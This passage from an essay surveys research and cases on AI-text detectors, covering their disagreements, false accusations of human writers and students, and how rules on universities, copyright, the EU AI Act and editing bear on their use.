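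In the study's main experiment, four models wrote texts for 45 tasks, each with three versions of the instructions, ranging from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine writing. Kirichenko compared texts by the same model for the same task, scoring them with a fixed formula based on style, a trained classifier, a measure based on word probabilities, and a language model acting as judge. The change of instructions lowered the first three scores and raised the judge's. All four shifts were too large to be explained by chance alone. Two detectors can therefore disagree about which of two machine texts looks more like machine writing. The experiment compared only machine texts, so it doesn't show how often a strict brief or a house style would get a human writer accused of using a machine.

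*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) studied 135,389 human-written documents by non-native speakers of English, each in its original form and as revised by a professional editor. The editing company, which employs one of the researchers, did not allow its editors to use AI for rewriting. The table shows the percentage of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each of five detectors, out of the 13 tested, wrongly flagged.

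| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| RADAR | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| LastDE+ | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The same edits made MAGE less likely to flag a document and Fast-DetectGPT more likely. A second set of figures in the paper shows changes of somewhat different sizes, but in the same directions for the first four detectors in the table. MAGE's scores also fell more when the editor had changed more. The rates themselves are less meaningful, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a 0-to-1 scale and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. Some simple detectors flagged nearly every document at that threshold, which a user would have noticed and corrected. The researchers tested no commercial detectors.

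### What a false accusation costs

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that she lost the chance to write a book proposal after several detectors flagged her sample. McGraw says she wrote the sample herself, and the client told NPR that the detector results had not decided the matter. She now avoids dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, so that her writing will look more human. Another writer, Janelle Shane, could point to a publication date in her defense, because the passage that a detector flagged in 2022 with 98.7% confidence came from her 2019 book. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist quoted by NPR, explains that published text may be unusually predictable for a model trained on it.

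HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) reports that the student ombudsman for England and Wales published four cases of alleged AI misconduct in July 2025 and upheld three of the complaints at least in part. Three of the four students were international or spoke English as a second language. In one case, the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

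Current detectors may not be less reliable for people writing in a second language. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero labelled virtually no essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and its error rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. The researchers counted only high-confidence labels, so the finding may not apply to weaker flags or to the label "mixed". A university still has to check the tool and setting it uses, and the university in the ombudsman's case had not done so.

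### What the rules need to know

How useful a marked-up result is depends on what the rule prohibits. The master's programme in Isley and colleagues' study bans generative AI from applications altogether, so it matters little there that GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human drafts that a model rewrote. If a university allows a model to polish a student's language but not to write the draft, the case depends on which of these the model did, and current detectors often cannot distinguish them.

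Copyright rules depend more on who wrote which part. The US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance tells applicants to disclose machine-generated material unless the amount is trivial, and to describe what the human author contributed. An honest applicant already knows which parts were machine-generated and doesn't need a detector. If someone later disputes the claim, highlighting could suggest which passages to ask about, but it could not show how much a person had creatively changed them.

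Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text, or it has been under editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. If two newspapers printed the same machine-written article, one after careful checking and the other without reading it, only the second would have to label it, and analysing the words couldn't show which one that was.

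Las Vergnas makes the same point about intellectual work. One researcher has a model construct an argument and accepts it without question. Another develops and tests the argument in a long exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write up the argument, and it produces identical wording. Dividing the text more finely or adding more labels would not distinguish the two cases, because the difference isn't in the text. Las Vergnas recommends that writers document how they worked through drafts, logs and notes on decisions, while leaving out confidential material. These records are also incomplete and don't prove that the writer exercised real control.

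### Asking questions or making decisions

Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that he doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors himself, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. An editor with limited time can use a detector to choose which passages to check, and invented facts or sources in them may be easy to confirm. Without detectors, readers would still suspect some writers of using machines. In Isley and colleagues' study, admissions staff judging which essays were machine-written reached an AUROC of 0.70, measured against GPTZero's labels. If those labels are mostly right, readers who rely on their own impressions will wrongly accuse more people than a good detector would.

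The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, said in May 2026 that detectors create an environment "reminiscent of witch hunts". Even a flag meant only to prompt questions can do harm before anyone asks them. The admissions staff in Isley and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to essays they believed were machine-written, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether GPTZero had labelled them AI. A teacher who sees the highlighting before grading may mark the essay down without meaning to.

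LessWrong uses Pangram to enforce its policy on language models, especially for first submissions. In Ruby's sample of 160 posts from 2026, Pangram flagged 74% of those by new users and 6% of those by established ones. Moderators who had to investigate three out of four new submissions would soon be tempted to reject them on the score alone. That may be tolerable for a forum post, because its author can rewrite it or publish it elsewhere. Clarke similarly thinks an editor's suspicion should lead to a rejection rather than an accusation.

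A misconduct case has much higher stakes, and Turnitin warns against using its report as the sole basis for action against a student. Using highlights as a prompt is less objectionable if the teacher grades the essay before looking at them, then asks the student how they wrote the highlighted passage. Drafts or a version history can support the student's answer. The teacher can also ask the student to explain the argument. A poor explanation is concerning whoever wrote the words, but a good one doesn't show that the student wrote them, since people can come to understand a machine draft very well while revising it.
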